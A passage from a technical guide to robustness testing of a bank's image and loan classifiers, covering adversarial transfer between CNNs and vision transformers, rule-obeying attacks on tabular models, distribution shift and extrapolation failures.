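Images altered to fool one model usually fooled models in the same group much more often than models in other groups. But the difference between convolutional networks and transformers doesn't fully explain this pattern. On the CIFAR datasets, images altered to fool a BiT network rarely fooled a ResNet, although both are convolutional. Pretraining may explain some of the low transfer between these two groups, but they also differ in other ways.

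Even among transformers, the rate varied between versions of the same model. The large transformer in the table's ImageNet column takes images 512 pixels wide, and it misclassified 39.6% of the images altered to fool the smaller transformer. A version that takes images 224 pixels wide misclassified 89.1% of them. A ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, misclassified 44.0%, so in this case failures were more likely to carry over to a convolutional network than to the 512-pixel transformer.

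The low rates may also understate strict transfer, because Mahmood and colleagues included images on which the attack had failed to fool the source model in their rates. On CIFAR-10, a single-step attack fooled the BiT network on only about 34% of images. If the 5.7% rate came from that attack, up to about 17% of the images that fooled the BiT network could also have fooled the transformer. The two multi-step attacks fooled the BiT network every time, so their rates would not be understated in this way.

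### Why both findings can be true

A distortion such as blur removes the same information whichever model is being tested. Models that learned similar cues from similar data lose the same cues, so they tend to fail on the same pictures. An attack instead uses the details of the source model to choose among a vast number of possible changes, and an ordinary attack does not favour changes that also harm another model.

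In a simplified example, two classifiers, A and B, each score the right answer by adding the brightness of some pixels and subtracting the brightness of the rest, with equal weight on every pixel. An attacker who can make each pixel one step lighter or darker changes every pixel in the direction that lowers A's score. Suppose these changes also lower B's score at 60% of the pixels but raise it at the other 40%. A's score then falls by the maximum the attacker can cause, while B's falls by only 60 − 40 = 20% of that maximum. If each classifier changes its answer when its score falls by half the maximum, the altered image fools A but not B.

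The attacker could instead change only the 60% of pixels for which the same direction harms both classifiers. Both scores would fall by 60% of the maximum, and the image would fool both. So A and B can share a weakness even when the transfer rate from A to B is low. Real networks are far more complicated, but the same thing happens when an attack targets two of them together.

Mahmood and colleagues built such an attack. At each step it computes the gradients for a BiT network and a vision transformer, weighting the transformer's gradient towards the parts of the image that receive most attention. It then adds the two gradients and moves each pixel slightly in the resulting direction. They tested it on a defence that chooses one of the two models at random for each image. On ImageNet, images altered to fool only the transformer fooled the BiT network 26.3% of the time, so they would be expected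 to defeat the defence about 63% of the time. The joint attack succeeded 91.8% of the time with the same limit on the size of the change. This success rate is the average for the two models, so at least about 84% of the images must have fooled both. Attacking the transformer alone usually did not produce such images.

Nguyen and colleagues had seen something similar in 2014. They searched for patterns that three convolutional networks classified with high average confidence, and still found patterns with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

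### When a low rate reflects the attack

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, improved transfer without using the target model in the attack. They argued that ordinary attacks fit the source model too closely, and made two main changes for transformers. First, their attack treats the attention weights, which set how much each patch influences the others, as fixed when it computes the gradient, so it relies less on how that particular model combines patches. Second, it changes only 130 of the 196 patches at each step, chosen at random, so that the result does not depend on one exact combination. The attack also includes a term that encourages larger changes within the permitted limit.

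The researchers altered images to fool four vision transformers, then tried the images on other transformers and on four convolutional networks:

| Attack on vision transformers | Success on other transformers | Success on convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-step attack | 26.2% | 14.2% |
| Adapted attack | 58.7% | 42.6% |

Both rows used the same source models, targets and limit on the change, so success on convolutional networks must have tripled because of the attack. The best earlier method reached 35.6% on these networks. With one source transformer, the plain attack succeeded on 10.6% of attempts against convolutional networks, compared with 52.3% for the adapted attack combined with an earlier method. Architecture still mattered, since the adapted attack was more successful on other transformers than on convolutional networks.

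Wei and colleagues tested transfer from transformers to convolutional networks, while the experiment in which only 5.7% of images carried over tested transfer from a BiT network to a transformer. Wei and colleagues' result shows that a poorly suited attack can produce a low transfer rate, but not how far a better attack would raise the 5.7%.

Conversely, one method that considerably improves transfer between convolutional networks had an average success rate below 4% on every target when the source model was a vision transformer. The method disrupts the image regions that different convolutional networks all rely on, and Wei and colleagues suggest that these regions vary much more between transformers. A testing procedure that works for one architecture can therefore fail for another, even when both models take the same photographs as input.

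### Why transfer can be one-sided

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, images altered to fool the large transformer also fooled the BiT network 42.5% of the time, more than seven times the rate in the other direction. The 2026 experiment on robots that refurbish laptops also found more transfer in one direction than in the other, so such differences are not limited to older models.

Attacks may transfer more often in one direction than the other because one model is easier to fool. Classifiers A and B in the example have the same amount in common in both directions, since an attack on either lowers the other's score by 20% of the maximum. If A changes its answer after a fall of 15% and B only after a fall of 50%, the transfer rate will be high for images built against B and tested on A, and zero for images built against A and tested on B.

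Whether an attack transfers may also depend on the type of change it makes to the image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial changes filtered to contain only fine, rapidly varying patterns or only broad, gradual ones. Vision transformers were less sensitive than convolutional networks to the fine patterns. An attack on a convolutional network that produces mostly fine patterns will therefore probably have less effect on a transformer. This could explain some of the low transfer from BiT networks to transformers, but the BiT experiment did not test it.

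Shao and colleagues also concluded that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, with robust accuracy of up to 59.8% under a strong set of attacks. Mahmood and colleagues found no such advantage, as their two strongest attacks reduced every model to 0%. The disagreement may come from how much each study allowed attacks to change an image. When an attack defeats every model on every image, the results don't show which model would have withstood a smaller change. Comparing architectures therefore requires results at several sizes of change, including some at which neither model's accuracy is 0% or close to its original level.

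### What a pass on one architecture tells a tester

Suppose the bank's old convolutional network classified 92% of moderately blurred photographs correctly. That figure does not predict the transformer's accuracy. If the two models learned from similar images, the 8% that the old network misclassified are good candidates for failures in the transformer too, but the transformer might fail on only half of them, or on many others. The blurred photographs do not depend on the model, so the bank can easily check by running the same files through the transformer, comparing the accuracies and calculating κ.

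If the supplier trained the transformer on different images, the old list of failures is a less reliable guide to how it will fail. The same would be true of another convolutional network trained on different images, so the bank should ask about training data as well as architecture, including whether the supplier randomly blurred, cropped or recoloured the training images.

Passing a test on adversarial images built against the old model is weak evidence that a new model is robust. Mahmood and colleagues found that images built against a BiT network fooled the large transformer on only 5.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs, but attacking the transformer directly cut its robust accuracy to 0%. A bank that reused the old images would have seen robust accuracy of about 94% and might have approved a model with no resistance to a direct attack. A failed test is more useful because it reveals real failures,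 provided that the new model classified the original photographs correctly and the changes left the right answer clear.

If the bank has full access to the transformer, it should run gradient-based attacks on that model and check for faults in the gradient that could make an attack fail. Mahmood and colleagues checked for such faults with an attack designed for models whose gradients are misleading.

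If the supplier only lets the bank submit photographs and see the model's answers, the bank can combine gradient-free search with images built to fool several other models. At least one of those models should be a transformer with similar training data, and some images should come from a joint attack on more than one architecture. Passing these tests is evidence of robustness only against attackers with similarly limited access. For example, one defence switched at random between a BiT network and a transformer. Against a search that used only its answers, its robust accuracy was 32 to 73 percentage points higher than a single model's, depending on the image collection. But the joint attack, which used both models' gradients, still succeeded 74.0% to 91.8% of the time.

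A good result against attacks does not replace a distortion test either. Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study included five versions of ResNet-50 that had been trained to different degrees to resist adversarial changes. The most strongly trained versions were the most vulnerable to random distortions, and rotating pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%. The bank's classifier could resist a forger's faint noise and still fail when a customer photographs a passport sideways.

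The bank might also keep the old network as a check on the new transformer. This would catch some attacks aimed at only one of them, but it would probably help less with poor photographs. On sketches, κ between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer was 0.67, so the two misclassified many of the same pictures. A person would be a better second check on such pictures, since people's errors overlap much less with either model's.

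## Testing models of tables: why a test designed for images misjudges them

Loan applicants have reasons to adjust the figures on a form, so the bank needs to test its loan model against deliberate changes as much as its document classifier. Software that attacks image classifiers can also run on a neural network for tables, because images and table rows are both lists of numbers. But many of the rows it produces describe loans that could not exist. If the tester counts those rows as failed attacks, the model will look more robust than it is.

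### A small change to a loan row

Take again the loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, with its instalment of 332.14. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the formula that links the instalment I to the amount L, the monthly rate R and the term T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

Suppose the model correctly predicts a default, and an image attack moves every column by 1% of its range in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. In a photograph, nobody would notice a change of that size. If the columns run up to 40,000, 2%, 60 months and 1,000, the loan row changes like this:

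| Column | Original | Change | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10,000 | −400 | 9,600 |
| Monthly rate | 1.00% | −0.02 points | 0.98% |
| Term in months | 36 | +0.6 | 36.6 |
| Instalment | 332.14 | −10 | 322.14 |

If the bank lends only for 36 or 60 months, the new term is impossible. Even with the term set back to 36, the formula gives an instalment of 317.76, which is 4.38 less than the one in the altered row. A validity check would catch this row. In the setting assumed in TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark by Simonetto and colleagues, the system then returns a rejection, so the applicant gains nothing.

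The tester could try to attack first and correct the row afterwards. In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues tried this with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image models. Against a neural network trained on public records from the lender Lending Club, PGD fooled the model on 22.20% of rows, but none of those rows was valid. They then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid row near each altered one. It found few, and none of them fooled the model. On traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, PGD fooled the model on every row. The solver made every row valid, but none of the corrected rows fooled the model. The search therefore has to take the rules for a valid row into account while it runs.

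They use four types of rule. Some columns are immutable, because the applicant cannot change them. Some have a minimum and maximum, and some must hold a whole number or a category. The fourth type relates columns to each other, as the instalment formula does. The Lending Club data have 19 immutable columns and ten such relations. The researchers took each column's minimum and maximum from the training data, so their attacks don't test values outside that range.

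### Gradient-based search that obeys the rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) adapts PGD to tables in a method called Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD). CAPGD turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. A term of 36.6 months has a penalty of 0.6, its distance from the nearest permitted term. Once the term is back at 36, the instalment in the example has a penalty of |322.14 − 317.76| = 4.38. For a rule that one column must not exceed another, the penalty is the excess.

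The attack then repeats these steps, ten times by default:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's error minus the sum of the penalties. Following this gradient makes the model more wrong but discourages changes that break rules.
2. Move the row in that direction. If it is now too far from the original, bring it back to the permitted distance.
3. Blend the move with the previous one, in proportions of three to one, so that the search keeps some of its momentum.
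4. Repair the row. Wherever a rule says that one column equals an expression in the others, recompute that column. In the example, this would set the instalment to 317.76.
5. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the objective from step 1, or if its best value has not improved since the last checkpoint at the same step size.

CAPGD runs once from the original row and once from a random point nearby, because a search from a single start can get stuck among invalid rows. On the loan data, TabNet, a neural network for tables, had 30.4% robust accuracy against the attack without its repair step and 6.3% against the full attack. Removing the repair step made almost no difference on the other three datasets.

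An earlier attack, CPGD, also used penalties but reduced its step size on a fixed schedule. It did not lower the robust accuracy of any of the five loan models that Simonetto and colleagues tested. CAPGD lowered their robust accuracy from 66–70% to 0.2–55.5%. Across all the models and datasets in the study, CPGD succeeded on 132 original rows, while CAPGD succeeded on all of those and 6,597 more. An attack can therefore obey every domain constraint and still be too weak to serve as a robustness test.

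### Gradient-free search with three objectives

CAPGD needs a differentiable model, so the bank can't run it on a tree ensemble. MOEVA, the other attack in the 2021 paper, needs only the probability that the model assigns to each outcome. It tries to minimise three quantities at once:

- the predicted probability of the class that the attacker wants to escape, such as "will default"
- the distance from the original row
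- the sum of the penalties for broken rules

An attack succeeds when the probability is below the model's decision threshold, the distance is within the limit and the penalty is zero.

MOEVA is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. It starts with copies of the original row, because that row already satisfies the rules. In each generation, it creates new candidates by combining a stretch of columns from one existing candidate with the rest from another, then randomly changing some of the columns that the attacker controls. It then selects which candidates to keep.

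To see how selection works, suppose four candidates have these values:

| Candidate | Predicted risk of default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4 |

A beats C on risk and distance and ties on the penalty, so MOEVA ranks A above C. No other candidate is at least as good as A, B or D on all three measures, so these three survive first. If the decision threshold and the distance limit are both 0.5, B is already a successful attack. D breaks a rule, but it contains changes that greatly reduce the predicted risk, and a descendant may combine them with valid values elsewhere.

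On the Lending Club data, MOEVA produced valid rows that fooled a random forest on 41.51% of attempts. An older attack on trees, which ignored the rules, produced none. Against the neural network on the same data, MOEVA succeeded on 97.48% of attempts.

### Running both searches

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. This saves time because CAPGD, a gradient search, deals quickly with the easy rows. For one loan model, CAA took 10 seconds, while MOEVA alone took 50. Each search also finds failures that the other misses. When Simonetto and colleagues compared the attacks on four datasets, 477 original rows led to failures only under CAPGD and 953 only under MOEVA.

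The second search can make a large difference. On the botnet data, CAPGD left TabNet's robust accuracy unchanged at 96.1%, while CAA reduced it to 0%. These data have 360 rules, and Simonetto and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that penalties for so many rules pull the gradient in conflicting directions, which would explain why the gradient-based search fails.

MOEVA can also miss failures if it stops too soon. In the 2021 experiment, its success rate against a botnet detector was 12.92% after 100 generations and 99.48% after 500. A tester who stopped at 100 would have called a very fragile model robust. It therefore makes sense to keep adding generations until the success rate stops changing, and a test report should give the number of generations used.

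These studies also limit the size of the change, usually to a straight-line distance of 0.5 between the original row and the changed one. If every column runs from 0 to 1, an attack could change 25 columns by a tenth of their range each, or a single column by half its range. In the example, half the range of the amount is 20,000, which could turn a loan of 10,000 into one of 30,000, and the right decision might then be different. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had checked the available measures of a noticeable change against human judgement. But large changes don't explain all the failures, because when the same researchers halved the limit to 0.25, the robust accuracy of two of the five loan models was still below 1%.

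### What robust accuracy means here

In these experiments, robust accuracy covers only one class of rows, such as loans that ended in default or web addresses used for phishing. It therefore equals recall, the share of bad cases that the model still flags after the attack. Changing the model's prediction for a good loan from "repaid" to "default" would not count, because the attacks start only from bad loans. An attack that produces an invalid row counts as a failed attack and as a correct answer by the model.

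Suppose the bank tests a model on 1,000 loans that ended in default. The model flags 702 of them before any attack, 369 after the CAPGD attack (a robust accuracy of 36.9%) and 56 after the CAA attack (5.6%). These percentages don't measure how many borrowers who would repay are wrongly flagged.

A useless model can therefore get a perfect score. One version of TabNet in TabularBench flagged every loan as a default. Its robust accuracy was 100%, but its accuracy over all loans was 20.1%, the share of loans that defaulted. A report on robust accuracy should always include a measure that also covers the good cases, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which was 0 for this model.

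### Nine models under the same attacks

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared nine table models of three kinds. Two were tree ensembles, XGBoost and a random forest. Five were deep tabular models, which are neural networks trained on a single table: RLN, STG, TabNet, TabTransformer and VIME. The other two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, were tabular foundation models, which were given up to 10,000 labelled rows as context.

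The researchers ran CAPGD and CAA five times each on credit data, phishing URLs and records of intensive-care patients. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's parameters and, for the foundation models, the context. They left the context itself unaltered, so their results don't cover attacks that poison the labelled rows. These are the robust accuracies for credit and URLs:

| Model | Credit: original | CAPGD | CAA | URLs: original | CAPGD | CAA |
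|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 68.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 11.5% | 10.6% |
| STG | 66.0% | 56.1% | 52.6% | 93.3% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| TabNet | 67.5% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 93.4% | 17.9% | 9.1% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% | 36.9% | 5.6% | 93.6% | 9.4% | 8.3% |
| VIME | 67.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 92.5% | 54.4% | 47.1% |
| Random forest | 64.6% | cannot run | 27.5% | 95.9% | cannot run | 48.3% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | cannot run | 10.3% | 97.4% | cannot run | 16.3% |
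| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |

On URLs, TabICL appears the most robust of the seven models that CAPGD, the gradient-based test, can run on, with 82.9% robust accuracy. Under CAA, which adds a gradient-free search, its robust accuracy falls to 20.2%, below that of STG, VIME and TabPFNv2. On credit data, TabTransformer ranks second of the same seven models under CAPGD but fourth under CAA. A bank that chose between models using CAPGD alone could easily pick a less robust one.

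The same problem affects defences. Djilani and colleagues tried to make the foundation models more robust by replacing rows of the context with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. When they built these rows with CAPGD, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on URLs rose from 47.6% to 94.7% under CAPGD, but only from 25.2% to 25.9% under CAA. Building the rows with CAA instead raised robust accuracy under CAA to 69.4%.

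A model's input type is a poor guide to its robustness. On credit data, the nine models had similar recall before the attack (59.6% to 70.2%), but afterwards it ranged from 0% to 52.6%. The kind of table model isn't a reliable guide either, since the most and least robust models on this data were both deep tabular models. STG learns to ignore many columns, which may make it more robust by leaving an attacker fewer useful changes, but the experiment did not test this.

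Djilani and colleagues conclude that tabular foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best of the other models, but three datasets are too few to rank foundation models against the rest. The conclusion holds for the comparison with STG, but on credit data both foundation models were more robust than the other four deep models and about as robust as XGBoost. On the patient data they did worse, scoring about 31%, compared with 35.7% for XGBoost and more than 45% for four of the five deep models.

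### Can a test that ignores the rules still rank models?

TabularBench can be used to check whether an image-style attack ranks models correctly even when it gives the wrong robust accuracy. For this 2024 benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues ran more than 200 evaluations on five datasets, covering credit, phishing, botnets, malware and intensive-care patients. They tested the same five deep tabular models, with and without synthetic training data and with two training methods. The benchmark predates the tests on foundation models and did not include attacks on trees.

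For ordinarily trained models on phishing URLs, the two kinds of attack gave very different results:

| Model | Original | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

The two models that looked most robust to the attack that ignored the rules were the least robust to the one that obeyed them. The rule-ignoring attack was useless on credit data because it lowered no model's score. TabTransformer's robust accuracy stayed at 69.5% under that attack but fell to 7.9% under the one that obeyed the rules.

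The researchers conclude that, under standard training, robustness to the two kinds of attack is unrelated, but their correlations only partly support this. The correlation was only 0.15 on the credit data, but it was 0.62 on the patient data and also statistically significant on the URLs. An attack that ignores the rules may therefore put some models in roughly the right order, but a tester would have to run the better attack to find out whether it had.

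### Borrowing failures from another table model

Since gradient-based search can't run on trees, the bank might build altered rows against a neural network and try them on XGBoost. Djilani and colleagues tested this for all nine models. They used CAA to build rows against each source model, then measured the robust accuracy of every other model on those rows. Some of the results are below, with the direct attack for comparison:

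| Rows built against | VIME | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: no attack | 67.1% | 64.6% | 67.9% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Credit: the model itself | 2.8% | 27.5% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| Credit: VIME | – | 6.5% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 8.8% |
| Credit: TabPFNv2 | 47.5% | 30.8% | 32.7% | – | 22.7% |
| URLs: no attack | 92.5% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| URLs: the model itself | 47.1% | 48.3% | 16.3% | 25.4% | 20.3% |
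| URLs: VIME | – | 80.5% | 72.9% | 90.0% | 69.1% |
| URLs: TabPFNv2 | 93.8% | 82.2% | 53.1% | – | 67.2% |

On credit data, rows built against VIME did as much damage to XGBoost, TabPFNv2 and TabICL as direct attacks did. Rows built against VIME worked poorly on URLs. A direct attack on URLs reduced VIME from 92.5% to 47.1%, while rows built against TabPFNv2 left it at 93.8%. A tester who used only those rows would have wrongly reported VIME as fully robust. Choosing a source because it worked well on credit data would not have prevented this mistake.

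Transfer was also one-sided, as it was between image models. On credit data, rows built against VIME reduced TabPFNv2 to 9.9%, but rows built against TabPFNv2 left VIME at 47.5%.

Rows built to fool one model sometimes fool another more often than a direct attack on it does. On credit data, the random forest's robust accuracy was 27.5% under direct attack but only 6.5% on rows built against VIME. These rows obeyed the same rules and distance limit, so the forest's true robust accuracy can't be above 6.5%. The direct attack missed many failures, probably because the forest has no useful gradient and the attack had to rely on MOEVA alone.

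Rows built to fool another model, RLN, also help to explain TabICL's high score under CAPGD on URLs. Those rows reduced TabICL's score to 17.5%. Nearly all of RLN's failures came from gradient-based search, since CAPGD alone reduced RLN's score to 11.5% and CAA reduced it only slightly further, to 10.6%. TabICL therefore fails on changes that a gradient can find, but following its own gradient seems to be a poor way to find them. The domain constraints can't explain the high score, because they were the same for both models.

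The drops in recall in this experiment can understate how often failures transfer, because CAA returns the original row when it finds no failure. A source model that is hard to fool therefore supplies few altered rows. On credit data, CAA lowered STG's recall by only 13.4 percentage points, from 66.0% to 52.6%, and the resulting rows lowered TabICL's recall by 7.4 points, from 59.6% to 52.2%. If TabICL's whole drop came from the rows that had fooled STG, at least 55% of those rows (7.4 out of 13.4) also fooled TabICL.

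Failures of a tabular foundation model may not carry over even when the bank keeps the model and changes only the context. Djilani and colleagues built rows to fool TabPFNv2 with one sample of credit data as context, then tested them on the same model with another sample. Robust accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 9.2% when the context was the same. On the patient data the difference was much smaller, 35.4% compared with 30.8%. A bank that updates the context should therefore repeat the attack, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

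For its XGBoost loan model, the bank could train several neural networks on the same loans, build altered rows against each network and run them all through XGBoost. It should also run MOEVA directly on XGBoost, because rows built against other models may miss most of the failures. On URL data, such rows never brought XGBoost's accuracy below 46.6%, while the direct attack brought it down to 16.3%. The bank should count an original row as a failure if any altered version of it fools the model.

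### When the same row no longer means the same thing

The attacks described so far and corruption tests both change a row but keep its correct answer fixed. A loan model can also fail because the relation between the columns and the outcome has changed. For example, applicants with the same income, loan and credit history may have repaid in one year and defaulted in another. Adding noise to the columns doesn't imitate this change, because the tester would still score the model against the old outcomes.

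Suppose 200 of every 1,000 borrowers default, both before and after interest rates rise. The bank records whether the instalment takes up a large share of the borrower's income:

| | Defaulters with a large instalment | Repayers with a large instalment | Default rate among borrowers with a large instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 120 of 200 | 200 of 800 | 120 / 320 = 37.5% |
| After | 150 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 150 / 550 = 27.3% |

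Large instalments have become common among reliable borrowers, so they are now a weaker sign of trouble. If the bank declines anyone whose predicted risk is above 30% and uses a model trained on the old data, it will decline all 550 borrowers with large instalments, even though their actual risk is 27.3%. The model could overestimate risk in this way and still pass every corruption test.

Researchers distinguish this from covariate shift, in which the mix of rows changes but the relation does not. If x is a row and y its outcome, covariate shift changes p(x), the distribution of rows, and leaves p(y | x), the probability of each outcome for a given row, as it was. In conditional shift, the share of each outcome stays the same but the rows within each outcome change, as in the example. By Bayes' rule,

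p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x),

so a change in p(x | y) usually changes the relation between columns and outcome as well.

*TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a tabular foundation model, simulates both kinds of shift by giving real rows different weights. For covariate shift, it picks a random centre μ and gives each row the weight exp(−τ‖x − μ‖), where τ sets the strength of the shift. With τ = 1, a row at the centre has weight 1 and a row at distance 2 has weight 0.14. For conditional shift, it picks a separate centre for each outcome. A bank could make a test set by sampling its old loans with such weights, without inventing any outcomes. But the test set would contain only old loans, so it couldn't reproduce a recession if they all date from good years.

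Published results don't yet show which kind of table model performs best when the relation changes. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks tested traditional models under distribution shift but left the robustness of foundation models underexplored. It tests foundation models on three datasets, with shifts in the mix of outcomes, in socioeconomic group and in geography. Such comparisons are useful, but a drop in accuracy in a new region may be due to different people, a different relation or both.

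*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows how an average score can hide poor performance on a subgroup. It reports TabPFN's scores within and between three US states, Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Moving to another state lowered the average score only from 79.6 to 78.2. The worst-served subgroup scored much lower, at 66.8 within a state and 64.2 in a new one. An adaptation designed to protect such groups raised the worst subgroup score in a new state to 76.9. These results concern differences between groups and don't compare TabPFN with trees.

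The bank therefore has to compare the models on its own records. It can train each candidate on loans made up to a chosen date, or supply those loans as context to a foundation model, and test it on later loans whose outcomes are known. If accuracy falls, the bank can train a second model on part of the later loans and test both models on the rest. If the second model does much better, the later loans still contain enough information to predict defaults, and the old model has learned an outdated pattern. To tell whether the link between applicants' characteristics and default has changed or the mix of applicants has, the bank can compare default rates among similar applicants before and after the date.

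A foundation model has an advantage here because the bank can replace the old context with recent loans without retraining. But the bank knows least about the outcomes of recent loans. If a loan has a 36-month term, the bank may have to wait three years to learn whether the borrower repaid in full.

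## Testing inputs far outside the training data

The attacks on table models in the previous section kept every column within the range of the training data. Real inputs can fall far outside that range, for example when a clerk enters an applicant's income in pence instead of pounds, making it 100 times too large. Tree ensembles, neural networks and language models respond to such inputs in different ways, so a test that checks for only one sign of failure will miss failures in some of these models.

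### One extreme value, several answers

Suppose the true relation is y = 2x, the training data cover x from 0 to 10, and a tester enters x = 20. The right answer is 40.

Suppose models are trained to double a number, using inputs from 0 to 10. A decision tree's thresholds all lie in that range, so the tree gives the same answer for 20 as for 10. This is true of every tree in an ensemble, so the ensemble answers about 20 for an input of 20. A linear model that has learned the correct slope answers 40.

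A neural network's answer depends on its form. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. With one input column, the output of such a network is a line made of straight pieces, and it stays straight after the last bend. But the training data don't determine what happens beyond x = 10. Both of these networks fit the data perfectly:

| Network | Answer at x = 10 | Answer at x = 20 |
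|---|---|---|
| 2·max(0, x) | 20 | 40 |
| 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 10) | 20 | 20 |

A prediction that stays constant beyond the training data is wrong in this case, but it can be more sensible in others. An applicant's risk of default probably changes little between an income of one million and two million, so a model that extended a straight line would exaggerate the difference. The tester therefore needs some idea of the right answer before counting a constant prediction as a failure.

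Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, compared models on tables whose answers come from short programs, such as one that works out a price after discount and tax. Their main comparison used 100 tables based on school mathematics problems. In each, the models learned from the 102 rows with the lowest answers and predicted the 26 with the highest. About 96% of these test answers were higher than every training answer. For comparison, the researchers also tested the models on rows chosen at random:

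| Model | Exact answers, random rows | Exact answers, highest rows | Median R², highest rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| TabM, a neural network for tables | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a language model | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| PySR, which searches for a formula | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

An answer counts as exact if it is right to the nearest whole number. R² measures how closely predictions follow the right answers. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average of the test answers, and a negative value is worse than that.

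XGBoost failed as expected from the one-column example. TabM's result shows that a neural network can fail to continue a trend even though its form allows it to. TabPFN usually followed the trend but missed the exact answer, and more data did not solve this. Increasing the number of rows per table from 128 to 2,048 raised its accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on random rows but by only 0.4 on the highest rows. The small tables usually contained enough information to find the exact answers, since PySR answered every test row correctly in 72 of the 100. Loan defaults are much noisier than these calculations, so the bank can't expect exact answers, but it can check whether a model follows a trend.

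In 82.3% of the test rows, every original input column was within its training range, so a check that flags only unusual values in single columns would have missed these rows. Similarly, a loan can have an ordinary amount, interest rate and term that together produce more interest than any loan in the training data.

### Was extrapolation to blame?

*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports what looks like the same failure in a real system. The researchers trained XGBoost and three neural networks to set alarm thresholds for parts of a mobile network, such as how many minutes a part may be inactive before an alarm goes off. The training data covered seven days and the test data covered three later days. On one test day, a measure of inactivity reached 15.3, more than double its training maximum of 7.5. XGBoost's inactivity thresholds were off by an average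 of 143 minutes, with an R² of −113, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 minutes for the neural networks.

Trees cannot extrapolate, as the researchers say, but this does not explain these figures. A prediction that stays flat beyond the training range should be too low on an extreme day, yet they describe XGBoost's thresholds as severely inflated. They also limited the test values to the training range before XGBoost made its predictions, so the model never received 15.3. This would not change a tree's prediction, because 15.3 and 7.5 follow the same path through the tree.

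The errors are also too uniform to have come from one extreme day. If that day supplied a third of the rows and caused all the errors, its errors would have to average about 430 minutes to produce the overall average of 143. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, would then be about 248 minutes. The reported figure is 144, so nearly every row must have been wrong by roughly 143 minutes, including rows from ordinary days. The errors varied in size by about 13 minutes, almost exactly as much as the correct thresholds did. This would happen if XGBoost gave nearly the same answer for every row. A fault in training or output scaling would explain these errors better than one extreme day.

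A tester who suspects extrapolation can score the model separately on ordinary days. If it fails on those too, the extreme values are not the main cause. The tester can also take one ordinary row, raise the value in the suspect column in steps and see where the prediction stops changing.

### How a network becomes more confident far from its data

A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, its confidence in the winner depends only on the margin m between the scores:

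confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of 2 gives 88% confidence, and a margin of 10 gives 99.995%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this margin keeps growing along almost any direction away from the data. The argument has three steps:

1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. The combinations divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the class scores change along straight lines.
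2. If a tester multiplies an input by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are only finitely many.
3. In that region, the class scores rise or fall at constant rates. Unless the leading classes have exactly the same rate, the margin between them grows without limit and confidence approaches 100%.

Suppose the margin in the last region is twice the factor. At a factor of 1, the margin is 2 and the network is 88% confident. At a factor of 5, the margin is 10 and the network is 99.995% confident, although the input is now much less like the training data. A tree ensemble's confidence instead stays at the level it had at the edge of the data.

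Multiplying even a single column of a table can drive a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 100%. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) describes an earlier proof that this happens under certain conditions. The paper's own experiments used factors of only 2 to 4 for a table of dry beans and one of wines, because false confidence appeared at such small factors there. By comparison, entering an income in pence instead of pounds multiplies it by 100.

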